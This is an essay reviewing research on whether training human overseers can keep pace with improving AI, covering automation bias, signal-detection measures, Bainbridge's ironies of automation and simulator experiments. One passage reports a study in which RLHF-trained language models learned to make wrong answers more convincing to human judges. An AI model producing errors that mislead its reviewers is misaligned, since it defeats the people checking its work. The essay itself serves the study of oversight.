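# Can training human overseers keep up with the AI systems they supervise?

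## What human overseers do and what it would take for training to keep up

Human overseers are people assigned to check what an AI system produces or does, and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong, whatever their job title. Hospitals, airlines and software companies all depend on human oversight in some form, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, along with competence and training for the people who do it. AI systems now improve a great deal from one year to the next, while people learn about as fast as they always have. It is unclear whether any amount of training would let overseers keep telling wrong outputs from right ones as the systems get better.

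*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a good working definition of human oversight from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It describes oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and step in when their professional judgment, a set criterion or a legal rule calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to appoint and train overseers, and someone who happens to notice an error does not count as one. Oversight is effective under this definition if it makes harms rarer and less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

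The same paper lists three ways to achieve that, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to override bad outputs and accept good ones, ideally so well that the two together do better than either would alone.

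### Three overseers

A radiologist uses a tool that checks head scans for bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability for each scan. She looks at the images herself, then accepts or overrides the tool's reading. Gaube and colleagues use this case to show that oversight can have several layers. A senior radiologist may audit her decisions later, and a safety officer may monitor changes in the tool's accuracy over months.

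On a long flight, the autopilot does most of the flying while the airline pilot compares the instruments with the flight plan. The pilot must also take over at short notice if the autopilot disconnects or does something unexpected. This handover works only if the pilot already knows what the aircraft is doing.

A coding agent is a program built on a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests its own work over many steps, pausing occasionally to ask the programmer for approval. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that the programmer is both a user who wants the job finished and an overseer who is supposed to judge each step as an expert would. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan to describe what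 it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

### What training can and cannot give them

Training can teach an overseer three different things, and a course that teaches one may do nothing for the other two.

Task expertise is the ability to do the work, or judge it, without the system. The radiologist has it if she can find a bleed on a scan that no software has analyzed. System knowledge is knowing how one system works, where it fails and how often. She has it if she knows, for example, that her tool tends to miss small bleeds close to the skull. Monitoring skill is the ability to keep paying attention to a system that is usually right and to check it at the right moments. A pilot shows it by still comparing the instruments with the flight plan seven hours into an uneventful night flight.

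Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that overseers are usually domain experts, who can judge the output, or oversight experts, who have trained to detect AI failures. In the terms above, domain experts bring task expertise and oversight experts bring system knowledge.

These kinds of competence also go out of date at different rates. System knowledge is quicker to acquire than task expertise, which takes years to build, but a single software update can make it false while leaving task expertise intact. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how an update upsets what users have learned to expect from a model, so that the joint performance of people and model drops substantially, then returns to its old level as users relearn the system. If updates come often enough, overseers may spend much of their time relearning.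 Monitoring skill probably carries over better from one system to the next, though overseers get less practice at catching errors when a system makes fewer of them.

AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can do and how they fail. It is broader and shallower than system knowledge. For a programmer, knowing that language models sometimes call software tools that do not exist is AI literacy, while knowing how often a particular agent does so in a particular company's code is system knowledge.

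Training can provide only some of what an overseer needs. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and others: an overseer must have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own conduct (she is not exhausted, for instance) and the intention to do the job properly. Training mostly improves knowledge. In their workshops, people with a background in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. More time might have helped them, but more knowledge of the subject would have made little difference.

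Overseers can also lack power over the outcome. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors wrote feedback every week, but it was incorporated into the assistant only once during the term, and they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

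### How oversight fails, and how to measure it

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. It can lead to omission errors, as when the radiologist misses a bleed because the scan tool flagged nothing. It can also lead to commission errors, as when she orders treatment because the tool highlighted healthy tissue. Complacency is checking a system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant, as when the programmer approves the fortieth request of the afternoon without opening the file.

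The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If an AI tool misreads two of ten scans, a radiologist who agrees with every reading is right eight times but catches neither error. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the concept, left out studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched their answer.

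A general habit of suspicion can also pass for skill. An overseer who rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every error. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two with a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, F is the share of right outputs that she rejects by mistake, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. An overseer who catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 20% of the good outputs has a d′ of about 1.7. If a stern warning then makes her catch 95% of the errors but reject half of the good outputs, her d′ is about 1.6. She catches more errors but is no better at telling them apart from correct work. To claim that a course improved oversight, one has to show that it raised d′.

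Overseers can also lose competence. Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through lack of use, as when a pilot who has left the landings to the autopilot for months lands less well by hand. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work, so it also covers a junior programmer who never learns to find faults because the agent always finds them. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed 42 staff of a hospital group through their first year with an AI system that plans radiation treatment for cancer. Planning became 15% faster, but after some months one specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly. The evidence comes from interviews, workshops and think-aloud sessions, so it is limited to what clinicians noticed in themselves. Measuring how much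 skill they had actually lost would require testing them without the system.

### The question, stated exactly

Take an overseer who is just good enough to supervise today's system. She keeps up with the next one if

T − (F + U + S) ≥ R(next) − R(now)

T is the competence training adds between one system and the next. F is what the overseer forgets of that training, U is the task expertise she loses through disuse, and S is her knowledge of the system that becomes obsolete when the system changes. R is the competence an overseer needs to supervise a given system to a fixed standard of safety. Training keeps up if the left side stays at least as large as the right with each new generation of systems. An overseer with more competence than she needs can fall behind for a while without harm, but not indefinitely.

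Nobody can measure all of these in one unit, so the inequality is useful for sorting evidence but not for calculation. It does suggest a direct test, in which the same overseers review outputs from successive systems, some with known errors, to see whether their d′ falls.

Much depends on how fast R rises, and it need not rise as fast as the system's ability, because checking is sometimes far easier than doing. Anyone who can multiply can confirm the factors of a large number without knowing how to find them. Other work offers no such shortcut, and as a system makes fewer obvious mistakes, those that remain may be the ones that look right. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human review long before the content becomes too difficult for experts to understand, and that approval without comprehension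 is meaningless. If that is right, overseers can fall behind even on work they have the expertise to understand.

### How fast the systems move

Mathematics offers one of the clearest current measures of how fast AI is improving. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that the research group Epoch AI collected from expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Wolf (2025) gave 6.3% in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% in *GPT-6 Astra*,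 its announcement of the model. Epoch AI now regards the tier as saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

The two scores come from different versions of the problem set, because Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in the tier and removed 7 in June 2026. These changes explain little of the rise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 48 private problems in the original set, so a score of 6.3% means three were solved. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible as first written, solving three of the other 29 would give a score of only about 10%.

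The revision is also an example of a capability gap, which is how far a system outperforms its overseer on the task being overseen. Across all tiers, Epoch AI had to address errors in 42% of problems that experts had written and vetted. According to 量子位, OpenAI noticed more errors than expected during testing, and Epoch AI then used two AI models to screen for doubtful problems before mathematicians reviewed them one by one. Assisted oversight is when people judge with the help of other AI systems or automatic checkers, and in the inequality it can replace some of the competence that training fails to add.

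The two scores are fourteen months apart. Radiologists in the United States train for about five years after four years of medical school, so a doctor who began that training when Tier 4 appeared was in the second year when AI systems exhausted it. Pilots need less time to move to a new type of airliner, typically a month or two of classes and simulator sessions, and that type will then stay in service for decades. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, had scored 83.0% on the revised problems and was out of date within the year.

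A mathematics score is a poor guide to how fast a hospital's scan reader improves. It also measures what a model can do, which is only one of the things that determine R. The comparison applies most directly to people like the programmer, whose agent runs on general-purpose models of this kind and changes whenever those models change.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Different kinds of studies address different parts of the inequality. Theory about attention and rare events concerns R. Simulator experiments and trials of AI literacy courses measure T, usually soon after the training and with a single system. Studies that retest people after weeks or months estimate F, and comparisons of professionals before and after they adopt AI provide evidence about U. Accident reports and usage records cover work with real stakes, but they seldom allow a clean comparison between trained and untrained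 people. The long history of licensing shows how professions set and renew a standard. Tests in which the system outperforms the people checking it come closest to the conditions that overseers of future systems will face.

A search of preprints and the open web, but not of the medical databases, found no study that had followed the same overseers across several generations of models. The field study of the eight tutors lasted three months and Ehsan and colleagues' study lasted a year, but each covered only one system. Faas and colleagues note that most of the empirical work consists of short laboratory studies. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) used chat logs to follow 246 people from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but it examined how they phrased their requests, not whether they caught mistakes.

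The closest evidence comes from two trials by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the first, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. Ten of them returned for a second trial, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened their tasks by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. Both trials measured speed, not how well the programmers caught errors. METR also considers the second result unreliable because a growing share of developers would not take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do unaided. Any long study of overseers would face the same problem, and researchers may find it harder each year to recruit people willing to be tested without the system.

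## Why better systems are harder to supervise

Engineers faced the problem of supervising reliable machines long before language models existed. The classic account is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on in case something went wrong. She argued that better automation can make the work left to people more important and harder.

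### What automation leaves to people

She starts with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. They leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate, which tend to include the hardest parts of the job, such as stabilising a plant that is behaving strangely.

Automation also removes the practice that would prepare the operator for this work. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators brought a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners made it swing around the target. Someone who has only watched an automatic controller for years may have become a beginner again. He takes over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, and he may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy handling. He also has more trouble recalling how the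 process works, because people recall best what they use often. And he lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes early to build one, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

The rest of the job is watching for rare events. According to the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. An alarm helps, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The half-hour limit applies more directly to a pilot on a night flight than to a programmer, who has something new to read each time a coding agent stops for approval.

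Bainbridge thought another irony more serious. A plant installs a computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check that the computer is working properly. He cannot follow its calculations in real time, so he can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the plant automated those decisions because human judgement was not good enough, he has no clear basis for judging them. She called this "an impossible task". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) makes the same point about AI in medical diagnostics. "Impossible" is fair when the only way to verify an answer is to work it out again, but too strong when the work is much easier to check than to do.

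Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need operators to intervene, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". In a plant with frequent alarms, operators practise diagnosing faults as part of their normal work. Operators who rarely intervene need to get that practice another way. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies, not set responses.

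In the inequality, U (the expertise lost through disuse) grows as the system improves, and T (what training adds) has to make up for it. Bainbridge gave good reasons to think that the need for training grows with automation, but little evidence on whether training can meet that need.

### When it makes sense to check less

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machines, argued that an overseer can miss a failure without being complacent. Someone with several things to watch has to divide her attention, and a system that hardly ever fails should get little of it. Even if she checks it exactly as often as she should, some failures will happen between checks. A missed failure is evidence of complacency only if she was checking less often than an ideal monitor would have. *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes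 Moray and his colleague Inagaki as writing in 2000 that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

The same reasoning applies to an overseer who reviews AI outputs one by one. Suppose a programmer takes 5 minutes to check an output and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error takes 10 hours to fix. Checking saves time only if more than about 1% of outputs are wrong, so she should check every output when the error rate is above that level and none when it is below.

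*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found almost this pattern in a language model that reviewed drafts for a planted wrong figure. When truthfully told that errors were more common, the model looked up more figures on average. But nearly every review checked either everything or nothing, and the model switched from one to the other close to the break-even point. People may follow this pattern less closely.

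All of this assumes that the overseer knows how reliable the system is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort among projects. If she judges the AI correctly, her best policy is to put less effort into each project as the AI improves, and total output rises. If she overrates the AI, she cuts her effort too much, and over some range a better system makes the joint result worse. Consistent with this, Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a weaker one stayed more alert and improved their own skills.

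In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) answered the objection by reviewing the experiments. They concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, a strong claim that experiments on training can test. Their account explains complacency without the blame that Moray disliked. But it does not quite settle the dispute, because a busy person who gives a reliable system less attention may be doing what an ideal monitor would do.

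To tell whether overseers are complacent, one has to know how an ideal monitor would behave. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works this out for a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy there was the same however reliable the automation was, so reliability alone was no reason to look less often. In earlier data analyzed with the model, people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, while growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

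Checking can also be worthwhile for an organisation but not for the person doing it. Suppose an overseer earns a bonus for every correct output. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, careful checking earns her an extra bonus on at most one output in ten. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, checking earns her one on at most one output in a thousand, so the bonus has to be 100 times as large to give her the same incentive. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as errors become rarer. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showing that a rational firm may even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

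Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying the overseer a bonus for each one she corrects. Her reward then depends on how often the organisation plants errors, even if the system rarely makes its own. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. This loss of trust is probably less of a risk when overseers know that some errors are planted, as they do in Yin and colleagues' model.

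### When review does more good than harm

Yin and colleagues' model also assumes that an overseer never turns a right output into a wrong one. Real overseers sometimes do, and this matters more as the system's errors become rarer.

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong. As before, H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches and F the share of right ones that she wrongly overrides. Assume for now that every catch repairs an error, that every wrong override creates one, and that both kinds of error cost the same. Out of N outputs she repairs p × H × N and spoils (1 − p) × F × N. Review helps if the first number is larger, which means

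H/F > (1 − p)/p

The left side is how much more readily she rejects a wrong output than a right one. The right side is the number of right outputs for every wrong one.

Take an overseer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of right outputs, so that H/F is 16. For every 10,000 outputs, her review has these effects:

| Share wrong (p) | Errors without review | Errors repaired | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after review | H/F needed |
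|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 650 | 9 |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 495 | 515 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 500 | 502 | 999 |

With the weakest system, the overseer removes about a third of the errors. With the same skill, she multiplies the errors by five when 1% of outputs are wrong, and by fifty when 0.1% are wrong. Her corrections start doing net harm once the error rate falls below 5.9%, which means the system is right more than about 94% of the time.

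Some experts do much worse than a ratio of 16. *EduPanel* (2026) tested a system of three AI agents that rates teaching videos. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, a ratio of 4.4. Overriding every output they disagreed with would have improved the results only if more than about 19% of the outputs were wrong. But experts often disagreed with an output without changing their own rating, so their disagreement rates are only a rough guide to what they would override.

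### Sensitivity and strictness

d′ measures an overseer's skill separately from her readiness to reject outputs. Suppose every output makes her suspicious to some degree. Her suspicion of right outputs follows a bell curve around a low average, and her suspicion of wrong ones follows another around a higher average. d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. She rejects any output that raises her suspicion above a threshold. If she lowers the threshold, H and F both rise, but d′ stays the same.

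*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Gaube and colleagues add that poor interfaces and lack of time can keep overseers from noticing the cues they need. Their d′, which measures how well they distinguish faulty outputs from sound ones, therefore depends on their working conditions as well as their ability, and a better display may raise it as much as training would.

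The overseer in the table has a d′ of about 2.5. To break even while still catching 80% of errors, she needs 2.19 when 10% of outputs are wrong, 3.25 at 1% and 4.00 at 0.1%. At 4.00, she can wrongly override only 8 of every 10,000 right outputs, so these increases in d′ are more demanding than they look beside the rise from 9 to 999 right outputs per wrong one.

Even testing whether an overseer is that good would be hard, because she would wrongly override only about one in 1,250 correct outputs. In a test of normal length she would probably make no such errors, and an observed rate of zero makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by adding one half to each count and recommends combining the results of several tests.

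The overseer can also raise her threshold for rejecting outputs. If both kinds of error are equally bad and p is the share of outputs that are wrong, then by the formula Peh and colleagues give, she should reject an output only when a wrong output is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely as a right one to arouse that much suspicion. With her d′ unchanged and 1% of outputs wrong, she would then catch only 27% of the errors but wrongly override just 0.1% of right outputs. Review would help again, but it would only cut the errors in 10,000 outputs from 100 to about 83, including her wrong overrides. If 0.1% of outputs were wrong, she would catch about 6% of the errors. An overseer who adapts perfectly to a very reliable system therefore approves nearly everything, and her record will look much like that of someone who has stopped paying attention.

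### Changing the assumptions

A missed error may do far more harm than a wrong override. If it does k times as much harm, the ratio she needs falls to (1 − p)/(k × p). Her ratio of 16 is then enough if k is above about 6 when 1% of outputs are wrong, or above about 62 when 0.1% are wrong. A radiologist may be in this position, since a missed bleed can kill, while a false alarm may only require a second look at the scan. A pilot may not be, because disconnecting a working autopilot in bad weather can itself be dangerous. Even a high k only postpones the problem if the system keeps improving. With k at 100, the same overseer stops helping once fewer than about 1 in 1,600 outputs are wrong.

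Assuming that every caught error gets repaired is also optimistic. An overseer may see that a proof is wrong without being able to fix it, and this will happen more often as the capability gap widens. If she can repair only half of the errors she catches, the ratio she needs when 10% of outputs are wrong doubles from 9 to 18, so her ratio of 16 is too low even at that error rate.

She can escalate an output to a second reviewer instead of overriding it. When 1% of outputs are wrong, she flags 575 of every 10,000, and 80 of those are wrong. The second reviewer therefore sees an error rate of 14%, which is high enough for review to help. If he has the same H and F, he repairs 64 errors and spoils 25 right outputs, which reduces the total from 100 errors to 61. In effect, their ratios of H to F multiply, giving 16 × 16 = 256, well above the 99 needed. When only 0.1% of outputs are wrong, the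 pair would need a ratio of 999, so they still add more errors than they repair.

This multiplication works only if the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, and colleagues with the same training often fall for the same plausible error. Bainbridge added that the experienced colleague whom the operator calls for help may also be out of practice. Handing the second check to another AI system might help, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that a person is still accountable for the result, so the chain ends with a human reviewer whose time is limited. It also gives an example of how volume can outweigh gains in accuracy. If AI tools lead people to send an agency three times as many applications, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, it approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

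So far H has stayed at 80% while errors became rarer, but a better system's errors may also be harder to see. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong and four in ten of these errors are blatant. The overseer catches all the blatant errors and two thirds of the rest, so her H is 80%. The next version no longer makes the blatant errors, so only 6% of its outputs are wrong. Her H falls to 67% and her ratio is 13.3, below the 15.7 she now needs. She has lost no skill, but her oversight has gone from useful to harmful. If H had stayed at 80%, her ratio would still have been just high enough.

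Some evidence suggests that errors become more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people approve of. The training made the models no better at answering questions about a text or at programming. But when people had 3 to 10 minutes to judge an answer, the rate at which they approved wrong ones rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. These were models from 2024, and judges with more time might have done better.

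Language models also have more trouble detecting errors that are plausible. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model had a d′ of 5.08 for answers that belonged to a different question, 3.07 for answers that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2.57 for plausible wrong answers. Its d′ for its own mistakes was lower still, at 1.78.

Rarity also makes errors harder for people to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research in which human inspectors missed a disproportionate share of rare targets. But not all of the remaining errors are subtle. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that scaled-up models were still not dependable even on tasks that people find easy. An overseer could recognise a mistake on such a task but may not think to look for one.

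The overseer's prospects are much better if she knows where the system usually fails. Suppose 1% of all outputs are wrong, but 80% of the errors fall within a recognisable 5% of outputs. If she reviews only that 5%, 16% of what she sees is wrong. She then needs a ratio of about 5, and her ratio of 16 is more than enough. A course can teach this kind of system knowledge, though it may go out of date when the system is next updated.

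However, knowing which answers to check is not always enough. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model's answer was wrong on 76 of them (62%). At that error rate, even an overseer who overrides right answers more readily than wrong ones could correct as many answers as they spoil. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had answered correctly. On the questions it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and people adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not.

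## Simulator experiments on training people not to over-trust automation

Psychologists have tested for years whether training can prevent automation bias, mostly in simulators of cockpits and process plants. In a simulator, they can make an automated aid fail at set times and count how many people notice, whereas real equipment usually fails too rarely for such tests.

### How experienced pilots perform

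Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had experienced airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. The pilots missed 55% of these failures. The researchers also tested whether pilots would act on a false warning of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all of them shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Mosier and colleagues also report that when the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An overseer's account of what she checked may therefore be wrong even if she is honest.

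Sarter and Schroeder found a similar result when they simulated ice forming on an aircraft in flight, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Pilots made better decisions with an aid when its information was right, but did worse than pilots with no aid when it was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the aid.

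Ordinary professional training, then, does not prevent automation bias. Experiments with students give some idea of why. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those 6, while students without it missed 0.18.

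The experimenters had told the students with the aid that it could fail and that their other instruments could not. These students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still did better overall than the students without the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84.

In three further experiments, Skitka gave people scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each was. People showed no general preference for the computer. She concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look at other information, rather than because they look at it and dismiss it. If that is right, training has to improve monitoring skill, not just teach people that automation is fallible.

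### Briefings and prompts

Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether it helps to tell people about the problem. The 144 students in this experiment flew the simulator alone or in pairs, 96 crews in all. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Each crew received one of three briefings beforehand:

| What the briefing told students | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
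|---|---|
| They can check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check every instruction | 3.31 |
| They must check every instruction, because people tend to over-rely on such aids and make omission and commission errors, which they can prevent by monitoring and checking | 2.59 |

Only the third briefing made a statistically reliable difference, reducing commission errors by about a third. Even then, students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. None of the briefings reduced omission errors. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, but this had no effect on either kind of error.

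It makes sense that a briefing would help more with commission errors than with omission errors. When an instruction arrives, it cues a student who remembers the briefing to check the gauges. When the aid misses something, nothing reminds her to look, and she is busy steering. The "Verify" prompt did remind students to check, but it appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so they could easily learn to ignore it.

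Even the drop in commission errors does not show that the third briefing raised d′, because the experiment did not measure how often students ignored correct instructions.

Pairs did no better than individuals, perhaps because both members watched the same display and relied on the same aid, so their mistakes were not independent. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so the experiment was not a fair test of a dedicated second checker.

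In a 2001 study of 48 professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested a briefing on automation bias and prompts to verify, and found that neither had an effect. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect, since 48 pilots make only 24 two-person crews. A comparison of two groups of 12 crews would detect an effect as large as the one Skitka found in students only about four times in ten. Still, the result fits the earlier experiment with the false fire warning, in which a reminder of the other indicators did not get pilots to use them.

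### Practice with failures

Trainees can also learn about failures by experiencing them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared this with warning trainees about failures in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). They recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its reading for 10 seconds. The clicks recorded what each student looked at.

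The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults without the aid. On another day, the experimenters warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it, and the students then practised with it on ten faults. The aid worked perfectly for half of the students but missed two of the ten faults for the other half, and the experimenters gave feedback so that everyone in the second group knew about the misses.

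Both groups then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled most of them correctly, but it missed the tenth and thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

The first time the alarm missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only received a warning failed to respond before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms during practice. The second group had also checked more readings while no alarm was sounding, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

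At the second missed fault, the difference was almost gone, with 22% of the warned group and 18% of the other group failing to respond. The warned students had apparently learned from one real miss what the others had learned in practice. So the training helped by preparing people for the first failure, which may be worth a great deal in a hospital or a cockpit, where that failure can kill someone.

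Practice with missed alarms did not protect students from the false diagnosis. Overall, 74% ordered the wrong repair, at nearly the same rate in both groups. On earlier faults, both groups had checked about 60% of the readings relevant to verifying each diagnosis. Students who caught the false diagnosis had been checking 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey ran a companion experiment with 24 participants, some of whom encountered false diagnoses in training instead of missed alarms. These participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only received a warning, but they did not look up more readings while no alarm was sounding. According to Manzey and colleagues, about 21% of all participants accepted a false diagnosis in the test. That is about five people, too few to show much about whether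 the training prevented such errors.

In both experiments, trainees became more careful only about the function they had seen fail. This is reasonable, because a student who has seen the aid miss two faults and correctly diagnose the other eight has good evidence that its alarms are unreliable but none that its diagnoses are. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for people to trust each function separately, according to how well it works. But because practice protects people only against the kinds of failure it includes, the researchers recommend that training cover failures of every function.

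Training overseers on an automated aid's failures is practical when the aid raises alarms and makes diagnoses. It is much harder for a coding agent, which can go wrong in many ways at each step. An organisation would also have to find new failures and retrain its overseers on them each time the agent is updated.

Researchers are still working out how different kinds of failure affect people. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested how people's trust in and dependence on an aid for avoiding drone collisions vary with the kind of error it tends to make.

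### Checking without noticing

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used a later version of the life-support simulator to study what happens at a first and a second failure. They warned all 88 students that the aid was not perfect and told them to cross-check every diagnosis. At the end of the session, the aid gave a false diagnosis. For half of the students it had also given one at the start, and in between it had been right either 5 or 20 times. The table shows how many students in each group accepted the final false diagnosis:

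| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

A single earlier failure reduced commission errors from about 20% to 5%. It also reduced students' trust in the aid, which recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. Students did not check less as their trust returned. In the longer sessions, those who had seen an early failure looked up 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and the gap lasted for the full two hours. But the second failure was of the same kind as the first, so this experiment does not show that the lesson carries over to other functions.

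A gap between 92% and 97% seems too small to explain a fourfold difference in errors. Manzey and colleagues, who report the same experiment at greater length, examined the 11 students who accepted the final diagnosis. Six had not looked up every reading they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly say what the readings had shown when the researchers stopped the simulation right after each student's decision and asked. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

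Manzey and colleagues had found signs of the same thing in an earlier experiment with 56 students. Of the 18 who accepted a false diagnosis, 11 had looked up every reading they needed. Students who noticed that the aid was wrong had slowed down to study the readings, while those who accepted its diagnosis spent no longer on each reading than usual. They probably had the expertise to identify the fault themselves, because 93% of students working without an aid did so correctly. Students made commission errors about equally often whether the aid only diagnosed faults or also carried out the repairs.

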